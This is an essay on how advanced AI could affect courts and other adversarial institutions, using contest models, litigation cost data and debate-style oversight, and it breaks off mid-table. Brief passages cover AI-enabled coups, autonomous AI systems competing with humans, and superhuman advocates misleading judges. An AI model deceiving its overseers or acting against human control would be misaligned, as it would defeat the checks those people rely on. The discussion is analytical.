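# How Advanced AI Could Change Courts, Conflict and Other Adversarial Institutions

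## Adversarial institutions and what keeps them in balance

An adversarial institution, such as a court or an election, is a lasting arrangement that reaches decisions by letting rivals contest them under shared rules. It has four parts: contestants who want incompatible outcomes, a judge who chooses between them, rules about how they may compete, and some means of making the loser accept the result. The judge in a lawsuit is an official or a jury, while in an election it is the voters, and enforcement depends on whether a defeated government leaves office. Deterrence between states, where each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation, fits only loosely because it has contestants and some shared rules but no judge, and the rivals have to enforce the rules themselves. It belongs with courts and elections because it also works only as long as neither side can simply win.

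Whether such arrangements would survive AI far more capable than people is a fairly new question. In January 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, held a workshop on "multipolar" futures, in which many parties have powerful AI and no single one dominates. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* collects research questions the participants suggested. One is how AI in such a world would change the nature and severity of violent conflict. Another concerns democracy, because the rule of one vote per person "may be destructive and unstable" if anyone with resources can quickly and cheaply turn them into new agents. Others are whether artificial agents could make and monitor commitments better than humans can, and whether AI could enforce property rights or private deals. The list doesn't answer these questions or mention courts.

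### Conflict, cooperation and inquiry

Open conflict has contestants but no judge, and the stronger side takes what it can. For this reason, Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, objected to describing litigation as warfare. He pointed out that people with grievances come to lawyers as an alternative to fighting. Freedman, who taught legal ethics and wrote as a defender of the American courts, gave the example of Japan around 1990, where lawyers were scarce and some victims of traffic accidents hired gangsters to collect damages for a percentage. His source was a newspaper, and his inference that the shortage of lawyers caused the violence is a stretch. Still, the example suggests what people turn to when they cannot use a court.

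Parties who cooperate can find an outcome that suits them both. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) described a collector who left her paintings "in equal shares" to two museums without specifying which museum should get which picture. When the judge remarked on the difficulty, a museum's lawyer replied that the two were good friends and would work it out. Fuller thought a court would have done badly here, because the destination of each painting changed how much each museum wanted all the others, so neither side had a clear issue to argue. He called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension in every other. Limited speed and brainpower are only part of the obstacle, because the people affected by the decision also cannot take a meaningful part in it through proofs and arguments.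 Fuller added that nearly every lawsuit has a small polycentric element, so the limit on what courts can handle is a matter of degree.

Inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, is closer to adversarial procedure than its name suggests. Both have an impartial judge and a decision that binds the parties. But in inquisitorial procedure the judge leads the inquiry, and the lawyers do much less than in adversarial procedure, where the parties gather and present the case.

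### An ordinary lawsuit

Suppose one car hits another at a crossing and breaks the second driver's leg. The injured driver hires a lawyer, who files a complaint naming the other driver as defendant and stating what happened, what the defendant owes and why. The defendant files an answer admitting some points and denying others. In a suit like this, Freedman notes, the defendant's lawyer may also try to shift the blame by arguing that a garage repaired the brakes carelessly, that the manufacturer designed them badly, that a supplier sold the manufacturer brakes with a hidden defect, or that the injured driver was wholly or partly at fault. Each business blamed can become another party to the suit, with its own lawyer.

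Next the sides exchange evidence. In the United States, where this stage is called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. By the end, both sides have a fair idea of how a trial would go, and most suits end there because both prefer a settlement payment to the risk of continuing. If this one continues, each lawyer calls witnesses before a judge or jury, and the opposing lawyer cross-examines them. The judge decides which evidence is admissible but otherwise mostly listens. Then the judge or jury decides who pays whom, and how much. The loser may appeal to a higher court. If he neither appeals nor pays, the winner can ask the court to order the money taken from his wages or bank account.

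A trial is an odd way to find out what happened at a crossing, because the two lawyers who know the case best each have an interest in presenting only the evidence that helps their side.

### Fuller's case for partisan advocacy

Fuller's defence of the practice, which Freedman quotes at length and which a joint conference of American lawyers and law schools adopted in 1958, begins with a judge who investigates alone. She needs a working theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant. Fairly early on, a familiar pattern seems to emerge, and she labels the case accordingly. Evidence that fits the label then makes a strong impression on her, and she pays less attention to evidence against it. Fuller attributed this to an honest wish to bring order to the hearing, not to laziness or prejudice. His remedy for the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar" was a pair of advocates,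 each of whom keeps one reading of the facts under consideration until all the evidence is in.

Critics reply that an inquisitorial judge can pursue evidence that neither party wants disclosed. The legal scholar Peter Brett thought this outweighed every other consideration. Freedman answered that a judge who can pursue every line of inquiry can also choose to pursue only the most promising one, and that in practice European judges have relied heavily on a file that the police compile.

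The experimental evidence is thin. Researchers in psychology and law at the University of North Carolina ran a series of studies in the early 1970s, and the first purported to confirm Fuller's account of the judge's mind. Critics attacked its method so severely that Freedman, who agreed with Fuller, conceded that the study was useless. In a later experiment on investigators, those working for a neutral tribunal tended to stop searching once they felt sure of the answer. Partisan investigators did this less, and when the first evidence went against their client, they searched markedly harder than the neutral ones. People who faced a partisan opponent also passed on more facts that hurt their own side, apparently because they knew someone could expose an omission. Freedman himself warned that such simulations can prove little about real courts. The experiments give modest support to the claim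 that partisans search harder when they are losing, and that benefit depends on each side having a capable advocate.

### Semi-stable institutions

A semi-stable arrangement returns to balance after small or slow disturbances, but not after large or fast ones. A canoe, for example, steadies if a passenger leans out a little, or shifts slowly enough for the paddler to lean the other way, but if he stands up suddenly it capsizes and does not right itself.

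"Semi-stable" is a description of courts, elections and deterrence, not an established theory. Calling a court system semi-stable does not help anyone find how large a shock it can absorb, and there is no accepted way to calculate that limit. The closest idea in political economy is the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty thrives only in a band between a despotic state and no effective state. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, counts courts, independent regulators and competitive markets among the devices that keep a democracy inside that band. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces the paths of individual countries. Chile leaves the corridor with the 1973 coup and heads back after the 1990 transition, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it for a dominant state.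 The mapping is a useful illustration of a balance that survives some shocks and not others, but it is hardly a test of the theory, because the language models behind it may well have learned the conclusions of Acemoglu and Robinson's book in training.

### Four conditions

The balance in courts depends on four conditions: the sides are roughly matched, the judge can follow both sides' arguments, the cost of litigation limits how often people use the courts, and people obey the rulings. The same conditions, with some adjustment, matter for elections. Deterrence depends more on matched sides and on how much an attacker would lose by attacking, because it has no judge.

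Fuller's argument depends on the two sides being roughly matched. If only one party can investigate and argue well, the judge again hears a single account, this time from a partisan. The match doesn't have to be exact. Insurance companies have always had more money and more practice than the injured drivers who sue them, and courts have carried on. The worry is about a wider capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between two contestants, or between a contestant and the judge, including the AI that each can use.

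Fuller compared judges with voters. A judge who sleeps through the lawyers' arguments has failed at the job, while a voter who falls asleep in front of a campaign broadcast has done nothing wrong. This is because a court guarantees the parties a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and that guarantee would be meaningless if the decision made no pretence to rationality. A judge who stays awake but cannot follow the arguments fails in much the same way. Elections demand less attention and understanding from voters, though presumably some.

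Suing takes money, time and nerve, so people put up with most of the wrongs that others do them. The law itself filters out fewer suits than one might expect. Freedman traces a line of US Supreme Court decisions that treat suing as part of the constitutional right to petition the government. Under these decisions, even a malicious suit is protected if a reasonable litigant could expect to win it. In one case, an employer had sued a waitress for libel during a union dispute. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead even though a labour-board judge had found that he was retaliating against her and that her statements were true. Because the legal bar is this low, the burden of suing is much of what keeps weak claims out, and it also keeps out plenty of good ones.

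Obedience is the least visible of the four. A court has no troops, so it relies on officials, banks and employers to carry out its orders, and above all on losing parties to pay without being forced. It also relies on a government that wants the courts to work. Governments have had reason to respond to their citizens partly because they need those citizens' labour, taxes and military service, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) emphasises.

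### The general argument

The case for concern then runs as follows.

1. Adversarial institutions work tolerably only while these conditions hold.
2. Advanced AI could remove one or more of the conditions.
3. Repairing the institutions may take longer than the change that damages them.
4. So the institutions could fail.

The first premise seems the safest, although "tolerably" covers a wide range. Courts already do a poor job of serving people without lawyers, but they have not collapsed. When a condition weakens a good deal, an institution may get worse at its job for decades without failing outright.

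*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct statement on the second premise from a leading AI developer. It observes that social norms, law, police forces and armies are fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm, because they make it either impossible or unattractive. The paper says capable AI "could significantly disrupt these institutions" by giving any user expert knowledge of weapons and a large workforce, helping wrongdoers escape detection (though it might help investigators too), undermining defences faster than society can rebuild them, and removing a bad actor's need for human accomplices.

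This supports a neighbouring claim more than the one at issue, because Shah and colleagues have in mind a wrongdoer whom institutions ought to stop, not two litigants whom a court ought to judge fairly. They use the term "structural risks" for harms that emerge from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. A court overwhelmed by a million lawful claims would be an example. Their paper excludes these risks because they often call for new norms or institutions and are hard for a developer to address. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly claim that destabilising AI developments "could rupture the balance of power" between states and raise the odds of war between great powers. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual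 work.

No publicly known system meets that definition as of December 2026, but AI systems have quickly come closer to it. They now work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on their own, singly or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Skill at proofs may not carry over to court, though, because computers can check programs and proofs but cannot check in the same way whether a landlord behaved reasonably or a witness is lying.

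The third premise is that AI could bring change faster than institutions can adapt. Shah and colleagues say that defensive institutions typically take time to adapt to new forms of misuse, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that change could outstrip the capacity of social and political institutions to adjust. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on assertion rather than measurement. Shah and colleagues also give some reasons to doubt the premise. They expect AI abilities to grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort, which would give institutions some warning from one generation of systems to the next. They also want to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching software in critical infrastructure before attackers reach it. A legislature or a court could presumably get similar help. But abilities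 that grow smoothly with computing power and research effort could still grow very fast from year to year, particularly if AI takes over AI research. And even if AI helps draft a new rule of procedure, people still have to agree on it.

### Who has the AI

How far the argument goes depends on who has the AI, and three cases need separate treatment.

In one scenario, AI is equally available to all. Both drivers in the lawsuit have an excellent artificial lawyer, so the sides stay matched, perhaps better than they are today. But the judge now has to follow arguments from two superhuman lawyers instead of two human ones, and legal costs no longer discourage as many people from suing.

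In another scenario, some people have far better AI than others. The sides are then no longer evenly matched, and those with better AI may eventually stop obeying court rulings. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the extreme version, in which a small group seizes power and AI workers replace the people who might otherwise strike or refuse to cooperate. Such a group would no longer need the consent of the clerks, soldiers and officials who have traditionally carried out court rulings.

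In the last case, AI systems act for themselves, pursuing goals that no human gave them. *AI rights for human safety*, co-written by Peter Salib, treats such systems and humans as strategic competitors, much like states with incompatible aims, and warns of violent conflict between them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use and make law as well as be subject to it, so they might also appear in court as parties. Settling such a contest would require evenly matched sides, a capable judge and a reason for the losing side to accept the result. The threat of fines or prison may not give an AI system that reason.

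## When one side has better AI than the other

Courts depend on the two sides being roughly matched, and economists have a simple way to put numbers on how large a mismatch courts can take. In 1980 the American economist Gordon Tullock compared the contest for a political favour to a lottery. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets sold, and everyone pays for their tickets, win or lose. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) applies similar reasoning to lawsuits, where success also depends on who was really at fault.

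### The contest model

A contest model is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from its effort and the merits of its case. A common version is:

chance that side 1 wins = a·x^r / (a·x^r + b·y^r)

Here x and y are the two sides' efforts, measured in useful legal work (documents read, arguments drafted) rather than money, and a and b are the merits of their cases. The exponent r is decisiveness, or how strongly extra effort changes the chance of winning. If r is 0, effort makes no difference, and a side with four times the merit of the other wins four times out of five. If r is 1, a side that doubles its work doubles its odds of winning.

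Suppose a car dealer sues a manufacturer for $1 million, their cases are equally good and r is 1. The dealer should keep adding work as long as the extra chance of winning is worth more than the work costs. If a side's chance of winning is p, the formula implies that 1% more work raises it by about r × p × (1 − p) percentage points. At even odds that is a quarter of a point, worth $2,500 on a stake of $1 million. The dealer should therefore stop when 1% more work costs $2,500, which happens when it is spending $250,000. The same calculation applies to the manufacturer, so together they spend $500,000 on lawyers, half the amount in dispute.

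In general, each side spends r × p × (1 − p) × the stake. One side's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning, so p × (1 − p) is the same for both, and they spend the same amount of money even if their merits or costs differ. The side with cheaper work simply gets more of it. The odds are therefore:

odds for side 1 = (a / b) × (side 2's cost per unit of work / side 1's cost per unit of work)^r

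If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper for both sides, the cost ratio is still 1, so the odds don't change and each side still spends $250,000. The only change is that the same money buys ten times as much work, which the opponent has to answer and the judge has to read. If only the manufacturer gets the saving, its odds of winning become 10 to 1, and it wins 91% of the time.

A large cost disadvantage can outweigh the dealer's good case. If the merits favour the dealer 4 to 1 and both sides have equal costs, the dealer wins 80% of the time. If the dealer's work costs ten times as much as the manufacturer's and r is 1, its odds fall to 4 to 10, or a 29% chance. If r is 0.5, the manufacturer's tenfold advantage shrinks to its square root, about 3.2, and the dealer wins 56% of the time.

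| Merits, dealer to manufacturer | Who gets work ten times cheaper | r | Dealer's chance of winning | Spending by each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Nobody | 1 | 50% | $250,000 |
| 1 to 1 | Both | 1 | 50% | $250,000 |
| 1 to 1 | Manufacturer | 1 | 9% | $83,000 |
| 4 to 1 | Nobody | 1 | 80% | $160,000 |
| 4 to 1 | Manufacturer | 1 | 29% | $204,000 |
| 4 to 1 | Manufacturer | 0.5 | 56% | $123,000 |

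Hirshleifer and Osborne judge outcomes by whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's degree of fault, which they call justice, and by whether the total cost of litigation is low. In their analysis, both depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault. The two standards can conflict. When the cases are equally good but only the manufacturer can do legal work cheaply, the dealer's chance of winning is far below what its case deserves. Yet the lawsuit costs a third as much as one between evenly matched sides, because neither side gains much by spending more on a result that is nearly certain. A moderate asymmetry in litigation costs may even improve access to justice, Zhou concludes in *In Litigation*, but a tenfold gap is probably not moderate.

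The numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not predict anything about a particular court, because nobody can measure r or the merits from a case file. The model also assumes that each side can spend as much as is profitable, but a real dealer may not have $204,000. The spending rule fails when r is well above 1 and the sides are badly mismatched, because the weaker side then does better to spend nothing.

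### Settlement pressure and electronic discovery

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, reach a similar conclusion about the American courts. They argue that the result of a lawsuit usually depends on whether your lawyer is better than the other side's, not on how good your lawyer is in absolute terms. AI can make the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and motions, much cheaper. But if both sides respond by producing more of them, the outcomes clients want, such as a favourable settlement, may cost as much as before. This doesn't apply to legal work that has no opponent, such as estate planning, where they expect AI could help.

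Some of their figures suggest how hard the two sides already compete. The median partner at a large American law firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024. In a 2017 survey, patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side. Evenly matched sides in the contest model would spend that much on a $1 million dispute only if r were 2, and their combined legal fees would then equal the entire stake. This is unreliable as an estimate of r because a patent owner may be fighting partly to deter other infringers, which makes the true stake larger.

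A side can also win by making the case too expensive for its opponent. Curl and colleagues cite a basic premise of litigation economics, that the party with higher costs will, other things equal, settle on terms that favour the party with lower costs. The effect can be large, as in the example of the dealer with the 4-to-1 case. At equal costs, a trial is worth $640,000 to the dealer (an 80% chance of $1 million, less $160,000 in costs), so it should refuse any lower offer. With a tenfold cost disadvantage, a trial is worth only $82,000 to the dealer, while the manufacturer would pay up to $490,000 to avoid one. They could settle anywhere between those figures, depending on how they bargain, but even $490,000 is well below the $640,000 the dealer would have insisted on at equal costs.

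Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, offers a historical test of whether cheaper legal work makes lawsuits cheaper. The side that receives a request pays to search its own files and remove anything confidential between lawyer and client. Each side can therefore run up the other's bill, either by requesting too much or by burying the useful pages among useless ones. Curl and colleagues mention a case in which one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper, so that the opposing lawyers could barely read them and felt sick when they tried.

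When companies moved their files onto computers, search software could have made discovery much cheaper, but there were also far more documents to search. According to Curl and colleagues, discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of litigation costs when the parties use it. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of civil defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

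Curl and colleagues caution that the evidence on discovery is limited and that causal claims about digitisation are difficult. The Fortune 200 costs are per company, so they could have risen partly because companies fought more lawsuits, and the thousand-page estimate comes from lawyers whose clients have to produce the pages. It is also hard to say what discovery would have cost without search software. The evidence shows only that cheaper searching did not bring an obvious fall in what large companies spent on lawsuits. Federal rules may be part of the reason, because they require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. When each document costs less to produce, a judge may allow requests for more of them.

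Contracts show a similar pattern. Merger and acquisition agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. But more legal work isn't always wasted. The legal scholar John Coates argues that the extra pages are a valuable response to new legal risks.

### What repeat players already have

Lawsuits between unequal sides are nothing new. Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* divided court users into "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses, who go to court rarely, and "repeat players", such as insurance companies and prosecutors, who go often. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer called the essay perhaps the most influential ever published in the study of law and society, although Galanter described it as speculative and tentative.

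Some of the repeat player's advantages come from practice. It writes the standard contract before any dispute arises, has specialists at hand, and can start each new case at little cost. Its staff also get to know the court's staff. Galanter quotes a study of a small claims court where the clerk scheduled cases for the convenience of regular creditors and seemed more receptive to their version of events, because he knew them and not the debtors. A reputation for carrying out threats also helps, though a one-shotter can sometimes bargain well by seeming ready to fight whatever the cost.

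Other advantages come from having many cases. An insurer can gamble on each one, since its losses and wins average out, while an accident victim may have to avoid risk. The insurer can also trade money for better rules. It settles the cases that might set a bad precedent and fights the ones that might set a good one, so precedents tend to favour repeat players. Galanter cites research on car manufacturers and their dealers. A dealer who had lost his franchise might have had a lot at stake, but few of these cases threatened the manufacturer with a serious loss, so it could keep fighting until it got a favourable reading of the law.

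The US government is an extreme repeat player. In the figures Galanter used, its lawyers appealed only a tenth of the losses they could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, barely more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. But when its opponents appealed, the government won 56% of the time, compared with only about a third for other parties responding to an appeal.

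Evidence from ordinary courts is less clear. Khan's *'To Have and Have Not'* used historical records from civil district courts that include the litigants' wealth and how often each one sued. Repeat players were richer, as Galanter would expect, but wealth made no difference to who won, and the type of case mattered more. This result counts against a high r, at least for the debt cases that made up much of those early courts' business. But win rates are weak evidence either way. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* emphasises that cases that reach judgment are not a random sample, because parties settle some kinds of dispute more often than others. If a rich defendant pays off everyone with a strong claim and fights the rest, or frightens weak opponents into settling, its record at trial won't show how much its lawyers gained for it.

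AI would reduce some of these advantages more than others. It could give an accident victim expertise that only the insurer's specialists once had, but it could not spread his risk over a thousand cases or give him a reason to care about precedent. A company that represented thousands of accident victims with a single AI system could do both, but it would be a repeat player itself, and its interests might differ from those of any one client.

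### Will access to AI be unequal?

Falling prices are the main reason to doubt this scenario's assumption that one side has much better AI than the other. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

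Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a different measure and finds much slower declines. His index of list prices across the whole market, adjusted for ability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. His data do not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, though he notes that they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result. The two findings are compatible. Zhu observes that new models tend to enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so the best available ability costs about as much as ever even as last year's becomes much cheaper. Poorer litigants may therefore soon have very good AI while richer ones still have something better.

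The size of one side's advantage depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found wider gaps on narrower tests, with a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Models small enough to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. None of these comparisons measures legal work.

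Prices are falling so fast that a lag of even a few months could matter. If legal work became cheaper at Epoch's thirteenfold rate, a side using methods eleven months out of date would pay about ten times as much for the same work, as in the dealer example. With a four-month lag, it would pay a little over twice as much. This conversion is rough because it applies a rate of price decline to a lag in ability. It also covers only work that the older model can do. If the newer model finds an argument that the older one never would, a lower price would not make up for it.

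Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones probably understate the gap for a few litigants, because they only cover closed models already on sale, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased models. A developer defending itself in court could presumably use its best model on the case. Money still matters when both sides use the same model, because the richer side can run many more copies for longer. But people still have to do part of the work in a lawsuit, which limits the advantage. If they do a fifth of the work at the old price, even free AI for the rest would only reduce the total cost to a fifth of what it was.

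The law may keep access to AI unequal even where the technology does not. American states forbid people without a law licence from applying legal knowledge to someone else's particular situation, and in some states it is a felony. Curl and colleagues argue that these rules could deter companies from offering legal AI to the public, while lawyers can keep using it for their clients. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a form answering a debt collector's lawsuit. It won a court order protecting the volunteers, then lost it on appeal in September 2025. LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has been sued in several states for allegedly breaking such rules and has had to change how it operates.

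Scholars disagree on whether the licensing rules cover AI, and people already ask general-purpose chatbots legal questions. Two states have tried relaxing their rules, with opposite results so far. Arizona dropped its limits on who may own a law firm, and the number of authorised businesses there grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened the entry requirements for its scheme, and the number there fell from 39 to 11.

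A person who prepares a case by talking to a chatbot could also end up showing the other side things that a client could safely tell a lawyer. As a reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out, the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that 31 documents a defendant had made with an AI tool, and later shared with his lawyers, were not privileged because an AI tool is not a lawyer.

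Another reader of the newsletter raised what seems the best objection to this scenario. The gains from an arms race cancel out if both sides start level, but most people of modest means have no lawyer, so almost any help from AI narrows the gap. More than 70% of defendants in American debt collection suits lose because they never respond, and many of those suits have no merit. Suppose a debtor has the better case by 4 to 1, but useful legal work costs her fifty times what it costs the collector. With r at 1, she wins 7% of the time. If AI makes the collector's work ten times cheaper and hers a hundred times cheaper, her work still costs five times as much as the collector's, but she wins 44% of the time. These costs are invented, but they show how AI could help the weaker side even while the stronger side keeps the better AI. The objection is weaker for disputes between businesses that already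 have good lawyers.

### Does merit set a ceiling?

In the basic contest formula, a large enough advantage in cost overcomes any advantage in merit, unless r is 0 or one side has no merit at all. The lower r is, the larger the cost advantage must be. To bring a 4-to-1 case down to even odds, the weaker side needs work that is four times cheaper if r is 1, 16 times cheaper if r is 0.5 and 256 times cheaper if r is 0.25. The formula may overstate what cheaper work can achieve, because there may be a limit to what any advocate can do with a bad case.

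Suppose instead that half of the judge's decision depends on facts that no amount of legal work can alter, and the other half follows the contest formula. This limits how much cheaper legal work can help. The dealer with the 4-to-1 case and a tenfold cost disadvantage then wins 54% of the time instead of 29%, and its chance of winning never falls below 40%, even if its opponent's work is free.

Which version fits better probably depends on the dispute. If a borrower has a bank record showing that she repaid the loan, even a brilliant lawyer for the lender can do little. A dispute over whether a manufacturer ended a franchise "in good faith" leaves far more room for argument and for a skilled search through thousands of emails. Curl and colleagues note that there is a limit to how complicated some legal doctrines are, and that courts often set strict page limits. If both sides fill their pages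 with work of similar quality, merit decides the case again. But a page limit doesn't restrict the thought behind an argument, and it is hard to know how much a superhuman lawyer could do with 30 pages. Such a lawyer's ability to persuade a judge or jury raises further difficulties.

A merit ceiling would also help only parties whose cases reach judgment. The dealer whose trial is worth $82,000 may settle before a judge considers the merits. So even if judges are very hard to mislead, a side with much cheaper legal work could gain a good deal by making it expensive for its opponent to reach judgment.

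### What the scenario needs

Unequal AI could seriously damage the courts only if the gap were wide and lasting. Each new ability seems to spread within a year, but a lag can persist because the leaders keep developing new ones. The faster progress is, the wider the gap a given lag produces. When prices fall thirteenfold a year, a lag of eleven months creates a tenfold gap in price. If they fell a hundredfold a year, a lag of six months would be enough. Serious damage therefore becomes more plausible if progress accelerates or if developers hold back their best models for longer.

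A gap in AI quality would give one group a lasting reason to give up on the courts only if the better AI mostly belonged to the other group. If it went to dealers and manufacturers at random, individual judgments would be worse, but neither group would have that reason. In practice, the better AI would probably go to repeat players, who can spread its cost over many cases.

Effort also has to decide the outcome, either at trial or in the bargaining before it. Khan's results suggest that it may not have done so in simple debt cases. It is more likely to in large commercial disputes, where the law is vague and discovery is expensive, but the parties there can usually afford good AI too. The most exposed litigants would be individuals and small firms, such as the dealer in the example, with complicated claims against large companies.

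Finally, courts and legislatures would have to leave the imbalance alone. Curl and colleagues point out that American judges can already appoint neutral experts, as well as outsiders called special masters to manage discovery. A state could go further and give both sides the same AI, much as it gives poor criminal defendants a lawyer. On present evidence, the legal system seems quite likely to favour the better-equipped side somewhat more than it does now, at least in complicated cases. It seems much less likely that the result of most lawsuits will depend on who has the better AI while cheap models stay no more than a year behind the best.

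## Human judges and juries facing superhuman advocates

If a state gave both sides of a lawsuit the same superhuman AI, the advocates would be evenly matched again, but both would be far better at arguing than the judge or jury deciding between them. Courts already have a mild form of this problem. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a US federal judge, asked how a jury could choose between two expert witnesses when it needs experts only because it lacks their knowledge. With superhuman advocates, almost any contested point could raise the same difficulty, including points of law that judges now handle themselves.

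### Why rival advocates might bring out the truth

Economists have worked out when an uninformed judge can rely on people who want to mislead her. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* (Sanchirico, 2001) gives a simple example. The truth is a number from one to ten. A party knows it is three but wants the judge to think it is as high as possible. He may give a vague answer, such as "between two and five", but his range has to include three. If the judge announces that she will assume the lowest number in his range, his best reply is a range that starts at three, and she learns the truth. Similarly, if a car maker won't produce its brake tests, a court could assume the results were terrible.

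This works only if the judge knows what the party wants and what he could have told her. Milgrom and Roberts find that a judge who is that well informed and sceptical may not need competition between the parties, while for other judges competition is not generally enough. But a judge needs to know less when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for everything to come out is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Two parties fighting over a sum of money come close to meeting this condition, since any mistake that helps one hurts the other.

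Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996) models a jury that starts out biased and naively treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked what to show. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would give, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simplified version with the car dealer and the manufacturer shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of the relevant emails favour the dealer. Each side pays to read emails at random and shows the jury only the helpful ones. The manufacturer reads five emails on average to find a helpful one, and the dealer only 1.25, so a helpful email costs the manufacturer four times as much. If both spend the same amount, as they do in the contest model, the jury sees four emails for the dealer for every one against, and a jury that simply counts them gets the right answer, 80%. A jury biased towards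 the manufacturer acts as if it had already seen some emails on that side. The manufacturer then saves money by showing that many fewer, and the jury's count comes out the same.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a court may need two people to search for evidence. Suppose a single investigator is rewarded when his findings change the court's mind. Strong evidence for one side would earn him the reward, but if he then found equally strong evidence for the other side, it would cancel out the first and he would get nothing. He therefore has a reason to stop early or hide the second discovery. Advocates who each work for one side don't have this conflict. Fuller makes a similar argument for partisan advocacy, but his concern is the tendency to judge too soon rather than money.

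### What a capability gap breaks

These results don't require the advocates to be human. If both sides could read emails at a tenth of the cost, the jury in the example would still see four emails for the dealer to every one against. But it would see ten times as many emails, and the argument assumes that it understands them all. So advocates could cause trouble even when evenly matched, by presenting more evidence than the jury can understand.

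If the manufacturer alone got the saving, the jury would see ten of the manufacturer's emails for every four of the dealer's. A naive jury's estimate of the dealer's case would fall from 80% to 29%, the same figure the contest model gave. A jury that knew about the manufacturer's advantage could allow for it.

The assumption that nobody lies may also fail. Sanchirico points out that a party who can lie will respond to the judge's rule by saying that the number is exactly ten. A capability gap makes this worse because what an advocate can get away with depends on what the judge can check. A superhuman advocate might present a statistical analysis in which every sentence is true but the choice of data is misleading in a way that only another superhuman would notice. The opposing advocate would notice, but would have difficulty getting the judge to see it too.

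*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two opposed parties who both know the truth and report to a judge who does not. The parties can lie, but bigger lies carry larger penalties. In some equilibria the judge learns everything she needs, but only if she holds beliefs that Vaccari considers implausible. In the more plausible equilibria, the parties are honest when the case is lopsided and sometimes lie when it is close. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the judge does best to side with whoever makes the more extreme claim, and smaller penalties for lying widen the range of cases in which the parties lie.

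Vaccari uses the model to revisit a 1998 result by the economist Hyun Song Shin, who found that adversarial procedure always beats inquisitorial procedure when parties can withhold evidence but not misrepresent it. Shin suspected that the result depended on that assumption, and Vaccari shows that it does. When parties can lie at a cost, a judge who investigates for herself may do better if her information is good enough. But a human judge investigating a superhuman advocate's work might not get good enough information.

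### AI debate

AI safety researchers have a similar problem, because they want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed doing this through debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

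A weak judge might be enough because she doesn't have to check a whole argument, only a step on which the debaters disagree. Suppose the dealer claims that the manufacturer overcharged it by $310,000 across 1,024 invoices, while the manufacturer puts the figure at $250,000. The judge has time to check one invoice. She asks each side to split its total between the first 512 invoices and the rest:

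| | First 512 invoices | Other 512 invoices | Total |
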